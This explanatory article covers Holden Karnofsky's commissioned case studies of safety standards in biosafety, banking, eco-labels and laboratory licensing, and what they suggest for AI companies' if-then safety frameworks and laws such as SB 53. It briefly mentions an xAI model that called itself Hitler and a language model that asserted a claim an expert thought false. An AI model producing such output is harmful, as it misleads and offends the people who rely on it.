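# Holden Karnofsky's commissioned case studies of safety standards and their lessons for AI companies

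## What Karnofsky asked for and what he received

A safety standard is a set of rules for companies or products that aims to keep them from harming the public. Banks, airlines, nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens all work under such rules. Some are required by law, while others are voluntary, though customers, funders or peers may press for compliance. On 26 May 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), offered to pay for case studies of how standards in other industries began, how they spread, and how anyone checks that companies comply. He hoped the answers would help the people then drafting standards for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). On 20 June 2024 he published a list of 40 studies. He had also planned to publish his reflections on them, but apparently never has.

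Karnofsky is not a neutral party on AI companies, as he acknowledged in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. His wife is president and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in it, and he joined the company himself in January 2025.

### The theory behind the call

In an earlier 80,000 Hours interview on how AI could take over the world, Karnofsky named four things that would help humanity through the arrival of very advanced AI: research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security. He said his own work on standards was partly an attempt to learn what they look like in more mature industries (transcript on Podchaser).

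Karnofsky's call for case studies describes how a standard for AI might come to matter. A government agency, an independent nonprofit or an industry association would publish it. Under the rule he had in mind, a company would test, by a stated method, whether its AI system can do a stated dangerous thing. If it can, the company would hold the system back until stated safety measures are in place. Such a standard has to be protective enough that following it would cut important risks substantially, and practical enough that a company could follow it without giving up more business than the risk clearly requires.

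Companies then announce that they will follow the standard. Karnofsky could think of several reasons why they might. Managers may agree with the rules, want good publicity or a better defence against lawsuits, or have employees, customers and investors who care. A company may hope that its rivals will sign up too, so that caution no longer puts it at a disadvantage. Or it may expect regulation anyway and want the law to resemble rules it can accept. After the announcement, backing out would bring bad press at the least, and until there is a law, the threat of such consequences is most of what keeps a company to its commitment. Over the years the drafters revise the standard, enforcement gets stricter, and governments can eventually turn the tested rules into national or even international regulation.

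If all this worked, dangerous releases would become costlier and rarer. Companies would feel less pressure to release a risky model before a competitor did. They would also have a commercial reason to pay for safety research, because they would need it to bring powerful models to market within the rules. To support the theory, Karnofsky pointed to precedents in other industries, where companies follow demanding standards written by outsiders and some voluntary standards have later become law. He did not know how often that happens or under what conditions.

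### What he wanted to know, and on what terms

People working on AI standards disagreed about a number of practical questions, and Karnofsky wanted evidence on them:

- Who should draft and revise a standard, and whom should they consult?
- How complex and expensive can a standard be and still spread widely?
- Should a standard require audits, meaning checks by someone outside the company of whether it complies? If so, who is both independent enough and knowledgeable enough to do them?
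- What keeps companies from gaming the rules?
- Do voluntary standards shape later law?

Karnofsky based his criteria for choosing cases on the kind of standard he thought AI would need. He wanted high-stakes fields, such as pathogen laboratories, nuclear safety, aviation and drugs. He also wanted fields where assessing the risk takes knowledge and some creativity, and where auditors may have to be adversarial. Finance looked promising to him for that reason. Most standards are checklist standards, which a company meets by satisfying a fixed list of requirements. Karnofsky doubted that a checklist would be enough for AI, where precautions might need to be stricter when the signs of a dangerous property were stronger. That is closer to a risk-based standard, which requires someone to assess the risk of each activity and choose precautions to match.

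He also asked for what he called social-welfare-based standards, which protect the public or third parties. Firms have a profit motive to agree on product quality or on plugs that fit sockets, but he did not expect that motive to produce rules to prevent global catastrophes. He preferred voluntary standards, especially those that had shaped later regulation. He also wanted cases where standards had failed, such as bond credit ratings. The rating agencies misjudged borrowers' creditworthiness, and institutions that were supposed to be conservative took on too much risk.

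The default offer was $75 an hour or more for up to 50 hours of work per study, so a study that took the full 50 hours would pay at least $3,750. Writers needed no expertise in the subject. Karnofsky expected each study to run 10 to 50 pages, with the main points readable in one to three pages and every key claim supported by citations and quotations. Writers would gather material through reading and interviews. He also recommended language models as a research aid, but warned that he had found no source for a statement in one model's output that the strictest class of pathogen laboratory standards came out of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. An expert he asked was fairly sure the statement was false.

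Fifty hours, little more than a working week, is enough time to review the literature and talk to a few people but not to collect new data, so a study done in that time could hardly be better than the existing evidence about its industry.

### His own study: farm animal welfare

Karnofsky had already done one short study himself, based on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, whom Open Philanthropy had hired to work on farm animal welfare. Karnofsky knew very little about the subject beforehand.

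Several standards for the treatment of farm animals compete. Some describe what the industry already does, and nearly every producer meets them. Others, maintained by independent nonprofits, are stricter and have fewer participants. Karnofsky concluded from this that the first draft of a standard may matter more than any later one. People who revise a standard will probably try to keep about the same number of participants, so the original level of strictness tends to last, though a newcomer can still set up a rival standard.

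Bollard gave activists, including those who protest outside and take no part in the drafting, much of the credit for the many companies that had accepted higher standards over the previous decade. He was fairly optimistic about compliance. A company that falsely claims to meet a standard runs a risk even if no auditor ever visits, since a whistleblower or an undercover investigator may expose it, and the false claim may amount to consumer or securities fraud. Bollard also suggested holding "listening meetings" with companies before the drafting gets far, so that they feel included and can raise concerns. Karnofsky passed that advice on to people working on AI standards.

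All of this rests on one conversation, with a man whose employer was paying for some of the campaigns in question. The point about first drafts is Karnofsky's inference, with no revision history behind it. For compliance there is at least a later number. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours Karnofsky put adherence to companies' pledges to buy only cage-free eggs at about 50%, "maybe more", and called that pretty good. For hens it may be. A standard against catastrophic risks that half of its signatories kept would be a poor one. (A missed pledge is also not the same thing as a false claim of compliance, so the threat of a fraud case would do less to prevent it.)

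### The forty studies

The list has 40 entries. The table regroups them slightly, putting the environmental and ethical labels together.

| Field | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology, chemistry | 8 | Rose Hadshar on biosafety standards; Jeffrey Heninger on the boards that review medical research |
| Aviation | 4 | Patrick Levermore on the US aviation regulator; Morgan Simpson and Robert Trager on airline safety audits |
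| Nuclear | 6 | Alejandro Ortega on US nuclear power regulation; Carl Robichaud on non-proliferation |
| Information security | 2 | Nikhil Mulani on international security standards |
| Finance | 5 | Conrad Kunadu on the Basel Accords for banks; Conor Brownell on payment card security |
| Environmental and ethical labels | 4 | Harlan Stewart on the first US eco-labels; Jamie Harris on Fair Trade |
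| Other | 11 | Kevin Frazier on car crash tests; Georgia Ray on precautions against moon life during Apollo 11 |

The evidence behind the case studies varies a lot. Hadshar's biosafety overview and Kunadu's Basel study rely on histories and expert interviews. Hadshar's second study, on Canadian rules for pathogens, and Bill Anderson-Samways's study of the US equivalent can draw on inspection and incident records. An anonymous study of bank stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would stay solvent in a specified economic crisis, can draw on market data.

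Only 12 of the 40 listed studies appeared as web articles, reports or papers. The other 28 are shared Google documents. Moritz von Knebel wrote six of the 40. Karnofsky listed only those studies whose authors had agreed to make them public.

Open Philanthropy funded most of the studies, but some writers worked unpaid, and others submitted or adapted work they had done for another project. The list does not show which studies belong to each group. A paper by Joe O'Brien, Zoe Williams and Shaun Ee on how to roll back or shut down AI models after release appears to come from another project, because it is about AI itself rather than a standard in another industry. The studies cover high-stakes fields well, as the call asked, but they cover failures less well. None is about credit ratings, the example of a failure Karnofsky had given.

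### Can anyone verify that an AI system is safe?

The main objection in the comments on the call was that AI differs from many other industries in the most important respect. People in those industries more or less agree on what counts as safe and how to check it. With AI, the commenter wrote, no one knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and experts disagree even about what evidence would be enough. By this reasoning, the useful cases would be ones where the drafters of a standard had been similarly confused, or had admitted that no simple checklist would work and had asked companies to provide their own evidence of safety.

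A member of the European committee that is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act replied that disagreement is less of an obstacle than it looks. If the experts cannot agree on how to show that a kind of system is safe enough, the standard gives that system no way to comply. Where the law requires compliance, the company then cannot sell the system, and for an AI model on the internet that means keeping it away from EU residents. He added that the Act leaves companies some other options, but all of them involve expert scrutiny. In his experience, the easy cases are the systems that everyone can see are wildly unpredictable.

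This answers the objection for standards with legal force. It is a much weaker answer for voluntary standards, which Karnofsky most wanted to learn about, because a company that cannot meet a voluntary standard can decline to adopt it or drop it.

### From the call to if-then commitments

During 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, on turning the conditional rule from the call into company policy. The result is now the usual form of a safety framework, an AI company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic adopted the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That was less than four months after the call and nine months before the list came out. Most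 of what the case studies taught probably arrived too late for the first draft, which limits their usefulness if Karnofsky was right that first drafts matter most.

He explained the rule at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment, a term already used in the field, is a company's promise that if a model has a stated dangerous capability, it will have stated precautions in place, and that it will delay release or further development if it does not. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may release such a model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be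 highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not even keep the model. Karnofsky saw this as a compromise between people who expect such a model soon and people who think it will never exist, because the second group would be agreeing to little more than some testing.

The commenter's problem comes back in the testing. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to build a weapon with the model's help and be compared with a control group. Most tests instead give the model an easier task, such as answering biology questions. A model that does badly on those is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker, but one that does well may or may not be. The tests can therefore show that a model is still far from dangerous, but they provide little information once it no longer is.

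Anthropic has since ended up in that position. In May 2025 it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

By then he had led a rewrite of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old version matched capability levels to the safety and security measures that would keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Karnofsky reported that it had done some good. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help, if the policy had not forced many busy departments to work on the problem together. But the company could not have met the requirements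 for the next levels on the likely timescale without a pause that might last years. People took those requirements to include protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. Declaring that a model had reached one of these levels would have badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

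Version 3.0 turns the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and commits Anthropic itself to publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the change abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's post disputed that his position had been consistent over time, given that he wrote the if-then paper. Karnofsky answers that the policy was always open to revision, and that METR's original proposal let a company carry on if its competitors did, provided it was open about the danger. The record supports him on the escape clause. Still, the 2023 theory relied on backing out being damaging to a company, and Anthropic backed out of its most demanding promise, took the criticism and carried on. It had no way to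 comply with the standard, and could change it because it had set the standard itself.

The last step of the theory, from voluntary standard to law, has gone somewhat better. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, pointed to a draft EU code of practice under which companies commit to adopting a framework with the same core elements. Karnofsky wrote in the 2026 post that having such a policy is much of what the most promising regulation requires, and that no regulation close to passing would impose specific ambitious precautions or a pause.

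There is little trace of the case studies in all this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) used other industries mostly as a contrast. He argued that nuclear regulators quantify the risks of a limited set of accidents and drug regulators ask for trials with predefined measures, whereas the risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and mature practice could take decades to develop, as it had elsewhere. He therefore advised companies to publish rough commitments early and revise them often. The body of the article names none of the 40 case studies, although they include nuclear risk assessment and drug regulation. The 2026 post does not mention them either, even where Karnofsky says he would recommend "FDA-inspired" regulation, which would let developers make their own case that risks are low as long as it covers certain topics.

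He does keep returning to the industry he studied himself. In the 80,000 Hours interview he offered the cage-free campaigns as a partial model for AI. Campaigners would find measures that reduce risk and are cheap for companies, then press companies to adopt them one by one. He said this worked for hens only because such measures existed. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that pressure would go as far in AI, noting that xAI was still hiring after the press covered its release of a model that called itself Hitler. Karnofsky granted that AI companies are bigger than food companies and more willing to ignore protests, and thought that most of the work would be inventing the cheap measures.

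## Histories and expert interviews: how standards start and spread

Karnofsky hoped that voluntary AI standards would spread from company to company and eventually become law. Rose Hadshar studied how standards started and spread in laboratories that handle pathogens, and Conrad Kunadu did the same for international banking.

### Rules for pathogen laboratories

*An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023) covers rules to stop pathogens escaping by accident (biosafety) and rules to stop people stealing or misusing them (biosecurity). Hadshar spent about 40 hours on the work and does not name the experts she interviewed.

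She gives each main claim a percentage, the probability that she would still believe it after 40 more hours of work. This is not quite the probability that the claim is true, because another week of talking to the experts may not reveal a mistake they share. But the percentages show which claims she was less sure of.

| Claim | Confidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standards were to a significant degree reactions to incidents | 70% | The order of events, and histories of particular laws |
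| Voluntary standards prevented regulation in at least one case | 70% | Accounts of the 1976 DNA guidelines, some from people involved |
| Voluntary compliance may sometimes be higher than mandated compliance | 60% | One organiser's recollection and a later history |
| Voluntary standards may be easier to spread abroad than regulation | 80% | US, Canadian and World Health Organization (WHO) manuals in use in other countries |
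| Too little reporting to tell how effective the standards are | 85% | An expert and published criticism |
| The evidence that standards reduce risk is poor | 90% | An expert, and the difficulty of testing for rare disasters |

The evidence that incidents lead to standards is stronger for biosecurity than for biosafety. Congress ordered rules on transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a white supremacist had obtained plague bacteria by mail, and tightened them after the anthrax letters of 2001. For biosafety, Hadshar found no laboratory accident that directly caused a particular standard. She could show only that accidents were already happening when the standards were introduced.

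One expert told her that much of the field is "flying ~blind" on whether standards work, because nobody collects figures such as incidents per laboratory per year. Without counts from before and after a rule was introduced, interviews can't establish whether it helped.

The standards spread through funding as well as by example. One expert credited high international compliance partly to Canadian and US funding for regional biosafety associations, which was meant to keep dangerous pathogens from spreading. Two experts also found it useful to have a WHO manual alongside the American one, since some countries will never adopt a US standard on principle. Voluntary rules still leave large gaps. Hadshar points out that a rich American could legally make a pathogenic flu in their basement, as long as the purpose was peaceful.

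### The exception: recombinant DNA

Hadshar's main example of a standard that came before any accident is the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Soon after the technique became possible, scientists organised a pause in their own research until they understood the risks better. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California recommended a gradual restart, with risk reviews. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on those recommendations in 1976. The work turned out not to be particularly dangerous, and NIH gradually relaxed the rules, as the scientists had intended.

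The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, and critics expected companies to ignore them. Paul Berg, one of the conference organisers, recalled that companies followed them more closely than almost any university did. Company laboratories were in ordinary neighbourhoods, and Berg thought that if a company had flouted the rules, residents would have picketed it until it closed. Companies also had more money for secure buildings. Hadshar's 60% is based on this recollection, which hardly supports a higher figure because it is one organiser's memory, with no count of who complied.

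An organiser told Hadshar that the scientists also made the Asilomar recommendations partly as a defensive move to keep the issue away from the public and Congress. According to a later historical article on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, the committee's existence had made more restrictive legislation unnecessary.

The Asilomar case shows that experts can agree on precautions before anything goes wrong. We can't tell from it whether such precautions prevent disasters, because the danger was small and laxer rules would probably have done no harm either. The organiser also believed that every country had followed the Asilomar recommendations except Russia, in its bioweapons programme, which is a very serious exception for a standard meant to prevent catastrophe.

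### The Basel Accords

In *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, Kunadu (2023) studied a standard with a much longer record, the Basel Accords, which are international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

The story begins with Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank that collapsed in 1974 after bad bets on the dollar. US banks that had sold it Deutschmarks did not get their dollars. Goodhart, who has written a history of the Basel Committee, puts the collapse and the resulting turmoil in currency markets uppermost among the concerns of the central bank governors who founded it. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, they did so at the end of 1974. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, the committee's host. Kunadu's summary at one point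 dates the committee to 1930, which is when BIS itself began.)

The committee agreed on a capital requirement fourteen years later. Basel I, in 1988, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 million of loans needed $8 million of capital if the rules counted the loans at full weight, or $4 million if they counted them at half weight. The Latin American debt crisis had made the committee worry that banks' capital was declining. Commercial rivalry also contributed to the agreement. Kunadu reports that the US, and to a lesser extent the UK, feared that laxer rules would keep Japanese banks more profitable.

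Basel II followed in 2004, after almost six years of preparation. It tied the capital requirement more closely to risk and let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) faults Basel II for requiring too little high-quality capital and for using calculations so complex that outsiders struggled to monitor the banks' exposure. The financial crisis of 2007–09 began while countries were still putting Basel II into practice.

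Basel III, agreed in 2010 and completed in 2017, requires banks to hold more and better capital and enough cash to survive 30 days of stress. It also restricts banks' use of their own models, after the committee found what BIS calls "a worrying degree of variability" in the results. It backs up the risk-weighted requirement with a cruder rule that capital must equal at least 3% of total assets, however safe the bank thinks those assets are.

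The history of the Basel banking rules complicates Karnofsky's preference for risk-based standards over checklists. Basel I applied fixed weights to broad classes of loans, and critics complained that it missed differences in risk. Basel II let banks assess those differences themselves, but supervisors stopped trusting their assessments. Basel III keeps the risk assessments but backs them with a simple 3% rule that outsiders can check. An AI company that judges how dangerous its own models are is in much the same position as a bank under Basel II, and nobody has yet proposed a convincing equivalent of the 3% rule for AI.

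Technical experts from central banks and supervisory agencies draft the Basel Committee's rules in working groups, and impact studies estimate how a draft would affect actual banks. The committee then consults non-member countries and publishes the comments it receives. It decides by consensus and takes major decisions to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. BIS's *Policy development and implementation review* states that the committee's decisions have no legal force, and *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that its charter is not a treaty. Members turn the rules into national law themselves, and since 2012 the committee has run peer reviews of how faithfully they do it.

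The committee has members from 28 jurisdictions, but more than 100 have adopted the accords in some form. Kunadu attributes this to years of consultation and relationship-building, and to market pressure on banks and governments. According to the University of Oxford's *Key findings*, politicians want to attract foreign investors, regulators regard the rules as best practice, and domestic banks want a good reputation when they expand abroad. These motives can also produce "mock compliance", where a country formally adopts the rules but does not put them into practice.

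Even formal adoption is often partial. The University of Oxford's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* counts how many of 22 components of Basel II and III each of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries had implemented as of 2015. Nineteen had implemented none, 21 had implemented between one and nine, and five had implemented between 10 and 13. The figure of "over 100 jurisdictions" is accurate, but it counts a country that adopted two components the same as one that adopted them all.

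Kunadu calls his conclusions for AI speculative. He would not put effort into a Basel-like international standard soon, because the consensus it needs does not exist. Bankers at least agreed on what a banking crisis looked like, and had lived through several. He expects a similar effort in AI to do worse unless there are many warning incidents short of catastrophe. He also would not count on standards to slow AI down, because consensus takes so long to reach. He thinks voluntary standards are useful now, mainly for building up the people, agenda and institutions that later standards will need.

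That advice fits the history, but the people who wrote the Basel rules were central bankers and supervisors with power over banks at home. Once they agreed, they could do much of the enforcing themselves. A nonprofit or a group of AI companies that reaches consensus still has to persuade a government.

### Do voluntary standards lead to law or forestall it?

The DNA guidelines seem to have forestalled legislation. In the anonymous study of bank stress tests on Karnofsky's list, private practices instead became part of regulation. Banks developed stress tests for their own use in the early 1990s, Basel II incorporated them, and after 2008 central banks based their compulsory tests on the same techniques. Credit ratings also began as a private product, and from 1975 US rules limited certain investors to securities that approved agencies had rated highly. The study's author thinks regulators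 copied private practice mainly because it saved them work. The evidence for that motive is indirect, since it rests on the author finding no discussion of lobbying by the rating agencies, which were small compared with the banks.

The cases fit, at best loosely, a pattern in which voluntary rules delay legislation until a disaster and then supply the text of the new law. Recombinant DNA, where nothing went wrong, and banking, which had the 2008 crisis, are consistent with it. But US regulators adopted credit ratings decades before that crisis.

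The same author thought it "highly plausible" that AI companies' own governance practices would become law. This began to happen within about two years, and no AI catastrophe preceded it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic had introduced such a framework voluntarily in 2023. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, also commits signatories that develop the most capable models to a framework. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

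Legislators adopted mostly the form of the companies' frameworks. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, but each company sets its own thresholds and precautions. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a rewrite like Anthropic's in 2026 needs an explanation but no one's permission. The EU code goes further. Its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, though they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. The incident reports may turn out to be the more valuable part of SB 53, because Hadshar found that biosafety lacked them.

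The US government also leaves medical research institutions to regulate their own research, under federal rules. They do this through institutional review boards, the committees that vet experiments on people. AI Impacts (2023), a research group, summarises a study of these boards by Jeffrey Heninger. California, by contrast, has so far asked AI companies to regulate themselves under their own rules.

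The prediction was right, but writing the companies' practices into law did not make them stricter, and may have helped keep stricter rules out. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The companies' frameworks may have made it easier for legislators to settle for SB 53 a year later, though that is a guess.

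A standard can also gain force without a law requiring it. In *Green Seal and SCS*, Stewart (2023) describes the first two US eco-labels, which began in 1989 and certify products as environmentally friendly. Congress considered two bills on environmental marketing in 1991 and passed neither. Shoppers told pollsters they would pay more for green products, but in 1994, two years after publishing its first standards, Green Seal had certified products from only nine companies. It turned to advising institutions on what to buy. By 2023, more than 100 federal, state and local purchasing policies specified Green Seal, and Stewart thinks most of the demand for its certificates comes from such policies. Governments also buy AI, so they could specify an AI standard in their purchasing policies without passing a general law.

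Experts also could not agree on how to measure what the eco-labels certified, a difficulty that a commenter on Karnofsky's call had raised about AI. Green Seal and SCS both planned to use life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Two such assessments then reached opposite conclusions about disposable and reusable nappies. Green Seal switched to a shortened method and started with simpler products. SCS kept the full method and in 1993 released a detailed "report card" label, which critics found too complex for shoppers to understand. Both organisations continued certifying products without having solved the measurement problem.

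Courts can also lead people to follow standards. An engineer who commented on Hadshar's overview explained that people in chemical engineering follow standards whether or not a specific law requires it, because if a tank explodes and the builder ignored the relevant standard, the builder may face fines or prison for negligence.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that private, voluntary standards, drafted openly by many parties, are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI when ideal governance is out of reach. They draw on successes in earlier digital technology. But compatibility standards, which Karnofsky had set aside, are a weak guide to rules for preventing catastrophe. The DNA guidelines support Mueller and Yoo's position better, if one accepts the organisers' account of them.

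### Causes and missing failures

That account is hard to check. Many of the people these histories rely on helped build the standards they describe. They can explain what they intended and whom they had to persuade, but they don't know whether Congress would have regulated DNA research if Asilomar had never happened. More cases don't necessarily help. Dozens of countries have adopted the Basel Committee's banking principles to different degrees, yet University of Oxford researchers still report "surprisingly little empirical evidence" that compliance makes a banking system more stable.

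Karnofsky also wanted to know how often voluntary standards become law. Answering that would require counting the standards that few people adopted, and histories of those are rare. Hadshar mentions a possible example, ISO 35001, a 2019 international standard for laboratories. It is risk-based, as critics of checklists recommend, but it is expensive to obtain, and an expert who helped to set it up could not say that many laboratories had adopted it. People drafting AI standards might learn more from a study of why its adoption seems limited than from another history of Basel.

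## Inspection and incident records: laboratory rules in Canada and the United States

Hadshar's biosafety overview found that almost nobody collects the data needed to tell whether laboratory rules work. Canada and the United States collect some of it. Both countries license and inspect laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and record some of what goes wrong. Two studies on Karnofsky's list use those records.

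### Canada

Hadshar spent about 16 hours on *A case study of regulation done well?* (2023). She relied mainly on Canadian government documents and a conversation with an employee of the Centre for Biosecurity, the federal office that enforces the rules.

Canada passed its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009, and the Act took full effect in 2015. It applies to companies, universities and government laboratories. With some exemptions, anyone who wants to possess, grow, store or transfer a human pathogen in risk group 2 (moderate risk) or higher needs a licence, which is free. The licence lasts up to five years for group 2, three years for group 3 and one year for group 4, which includes Ebola. The holder must follow the Canadian Biosafety Standard and have a qualified biological safety officer. For groups 3 and 4, inspectors visit the site before the government issues the licence.

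People who work with the agents most useful to a terrorist also need a personal security clearance, which involves a background check. Anyone without a clearance may enter the relevant rooms only if a cleared person watches them the whole time.

Licence holders must tell the government if a pathogen escapes, goes missing or makes someone ill. Reporting an incident brings no penalty in itself, and the Centre often phones first to find out what happened. In 2020 and 2021 the median time from incident to report was six days, which Hadshar thought too slow for serious incidents.

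Inspectors visit group 4 laboratories every year, group 3 every three years and group 2 about every eight years. They used to visit group 2 much less often. In 2017–18 there were 45 inspections for 885 group 2 licences, a rate at which inspecting them all would take about 20 years. Group 2 laboratories account for a disproportionate share of reported exposures. Inspectors therefore spend most of their effort where an accident would be worst, even though accidents are more common elsewhere, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

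In 2021–22, Canada's roughly 1,000 licence holders dealt with 98% of compliance problems within the time allowed. By 2023 the government had revoked no licences and had prosecuted one person under the Act, a scientist who tried to board a plane to China with live brucella bacteria. Hadshar was 85% confident that compliance was very high.

The 98% figure measures how promptly laboratories fix problems, so it is limited evidence of how well they avoid them. A laboratory with fifty violations would get a perfect score if it corrected them all on time. Hadshar saw this difficulty and thought, with 60% confidence, that the incentives favoured resolving problems over avoiding them. For the worst accidents, avoiding problems matters more, because correcting a violation would not undo an epidemic it had already caused.

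About 5% of licence holders report an exposure each year, meaning someone came into contact with a pathogen or toxin. The rate of resulting infections is closer to 0.5%. Hadshar thought 5% seemed high but did not know what to compare it with.

In 2014 the government justified the regulations with a break-even calculation rather than a forecast of their benefits. It found that an outbreak like SARS would cost more than 200 times as much as a year of the regulations, so a 0.5% reduction in the annual risk would justify them. That means a drop of half a percentage point, for example from 1% to 0.5%. If the annual risk was already below 0.5%, preventing such outbreaks could not justify the cost on these figures.

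### The United States

In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the Federal Select Agent Program for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Select agents are the more than 80 pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as the most dangerous. Before holding any of them, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or, for threats to agriculture, with a branch of the Department of Agriculture.

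To register, a laboratory names an official responsible for compliance and writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved, and inspectors go through a checklist on site. Registration lasts three years and covers only the agents the laboratory has applied for. Inspectors return before each renewal and at least once in between, often unannounced.

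From 2003 through 2016, the program suspended or revoked ten registrations after serious violations. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call this a reasonably high proportion of the about 300 laboratories and other bodies registered in 2016, but they are comparing a 14-year total with one year's register. If the register stayed near 300 throughout, the program suspended or revoked fewer than one in 400 registrations a year on average.

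Laboratories also need the program's approval for certain experiments, such as giving a select agent resistance to a drug. From January 2014 to December 2021, the program received 113 requests from laboratories that thought they might need approval. Twenty of the proposals did need it, and the program denied eight because they could have made a human disease harder to control. The study's summary rounds the eight denials up to about ten. This is better evidence than the suspensions, because we know what the program stopped and why. But it covers very little research, since only nine of the 276 registered bodies accounted for the restricted work.

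The rest of the evaluation relies on three former CDC officials with experience of the program, who all thought registration was effective. One now works at a laboratory that the program inspects, where a colleague faced a year's wait to register. Former officials know the program well, but they are probably less critical of it than some others would be.

### Comparing the records

| | Canada | US Federal Select Agent Program |
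|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Human pathogens of moderate risk and above, and listed toxins | More than 80 listed pathogens and toxins |
| Size | About 1,000 licence holders | About 300 registered bodies (2016) |
| Sanctions | No revocations by 2023; one prosecution since 2009 | 10 suspensions or revocations, 2003–2016 |
| Inspections | Every one, three or about eight years, depending on risk | Every three years, with at least one visit in between |
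| Control of risky experiments | Written notice to the licence holder and safety officer | Federal approval for a few types; 8 of 20 denied, 2014–2021 |
| Exposures | About 5% of licence holders a year | No rate in the study |

Hadshar takes the absence of revocations in Canada as a sign that laboratories comply, while Anderson-Samways and Acharya take the ten US cases as a sign that the program catches laboratories that don't. Either reading could be right, but if both zero and ten are read as success, the count can't be used to distinguish a good regime from a weak one. A lax regulator would also revoke no licences. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since the US figure includes suspensions and most Canadian licences are for less dangerous work.

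Accident rates would be more informative. Comparing exposures per laboratory per year before and after a law, or better still exposures per hour of work with pathogens, would at least show whether laboratories had become safer. Canada has no figures from before its Act. Since the Act passed, exposures have stayed roughly constant while the number of licences has grown, so the rate per licence has fallen. Hadshar rightly calls this a weak indication. New licence holders may do less dangerous work than the older ones.

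Even with good figures, we could detect changes only in the more common incidents. With 1,000 licence holders, a 5% exposure rate means about 50 reports a year, enough to notice if the number halved. A 0.5% infection rate means about five, and a fall to three could easily be chance. A laboratory outbreak that spreads to the public is rarer still, so estimating that risk requires assuming that the laboratories with many small accidents are also the most likely to have a large one.

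Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a study of about 2,250 violations in the US program, which found that unannounced inspections turned up more high-risk violations than announced ones. Two of their interviewees explained that laboratories clean up before visits they know about. By comparing the two kinds of inspection, a regulator can estimate roughly how much an ordinary audit misses without waiting for a disaster.

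The 2021 Global Health Security Index rated Canada and the US equally on biosafety and on dual-use research (research that could be misused to cause harm). But Anderson-Samways and Acharya think Canada is clearly ahead on dual-use research, and Hadshar also rates Canada's system highly. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because both cite the same *Science* article in Canada's favour, and Hadshar got the reference from Anderson-Samways.

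### A pathogen on no list

The main reason for preferring Canada's rules is that they are based on risk, while the US rules are based on a checklist. A privately funded laboratory could take a respiratory virus that is not a select agent and pass it from animal to animal until it spreads more easily. The resulting virus could be more dangerous than many of the agents on the US list.

The Federal Select Agent Program does not cover this work because neither the original virus nor the new one is on its list, so the laboratory does not have to register or admit inspectors. Other US policies covered some research of this kind when *Catching bugs* was published, but only at institutions with federal funding. British rules require a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that those rules also do not cover repeated passage through animals,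 because it involves no gene editing.

In Canada the laboratory would probably have needed a licence for the original virus. To get a licence for research, it would have had to submit a plan for handling dual-use risks. The researcher would have to notify the licence holder and the biological safety officer in writing before trying to make the virus more transmissible. If the modified virus was not in the government's database of pathogens, the laboratory would have to submit a risk assessment, and the government would decide the virus's risk group.

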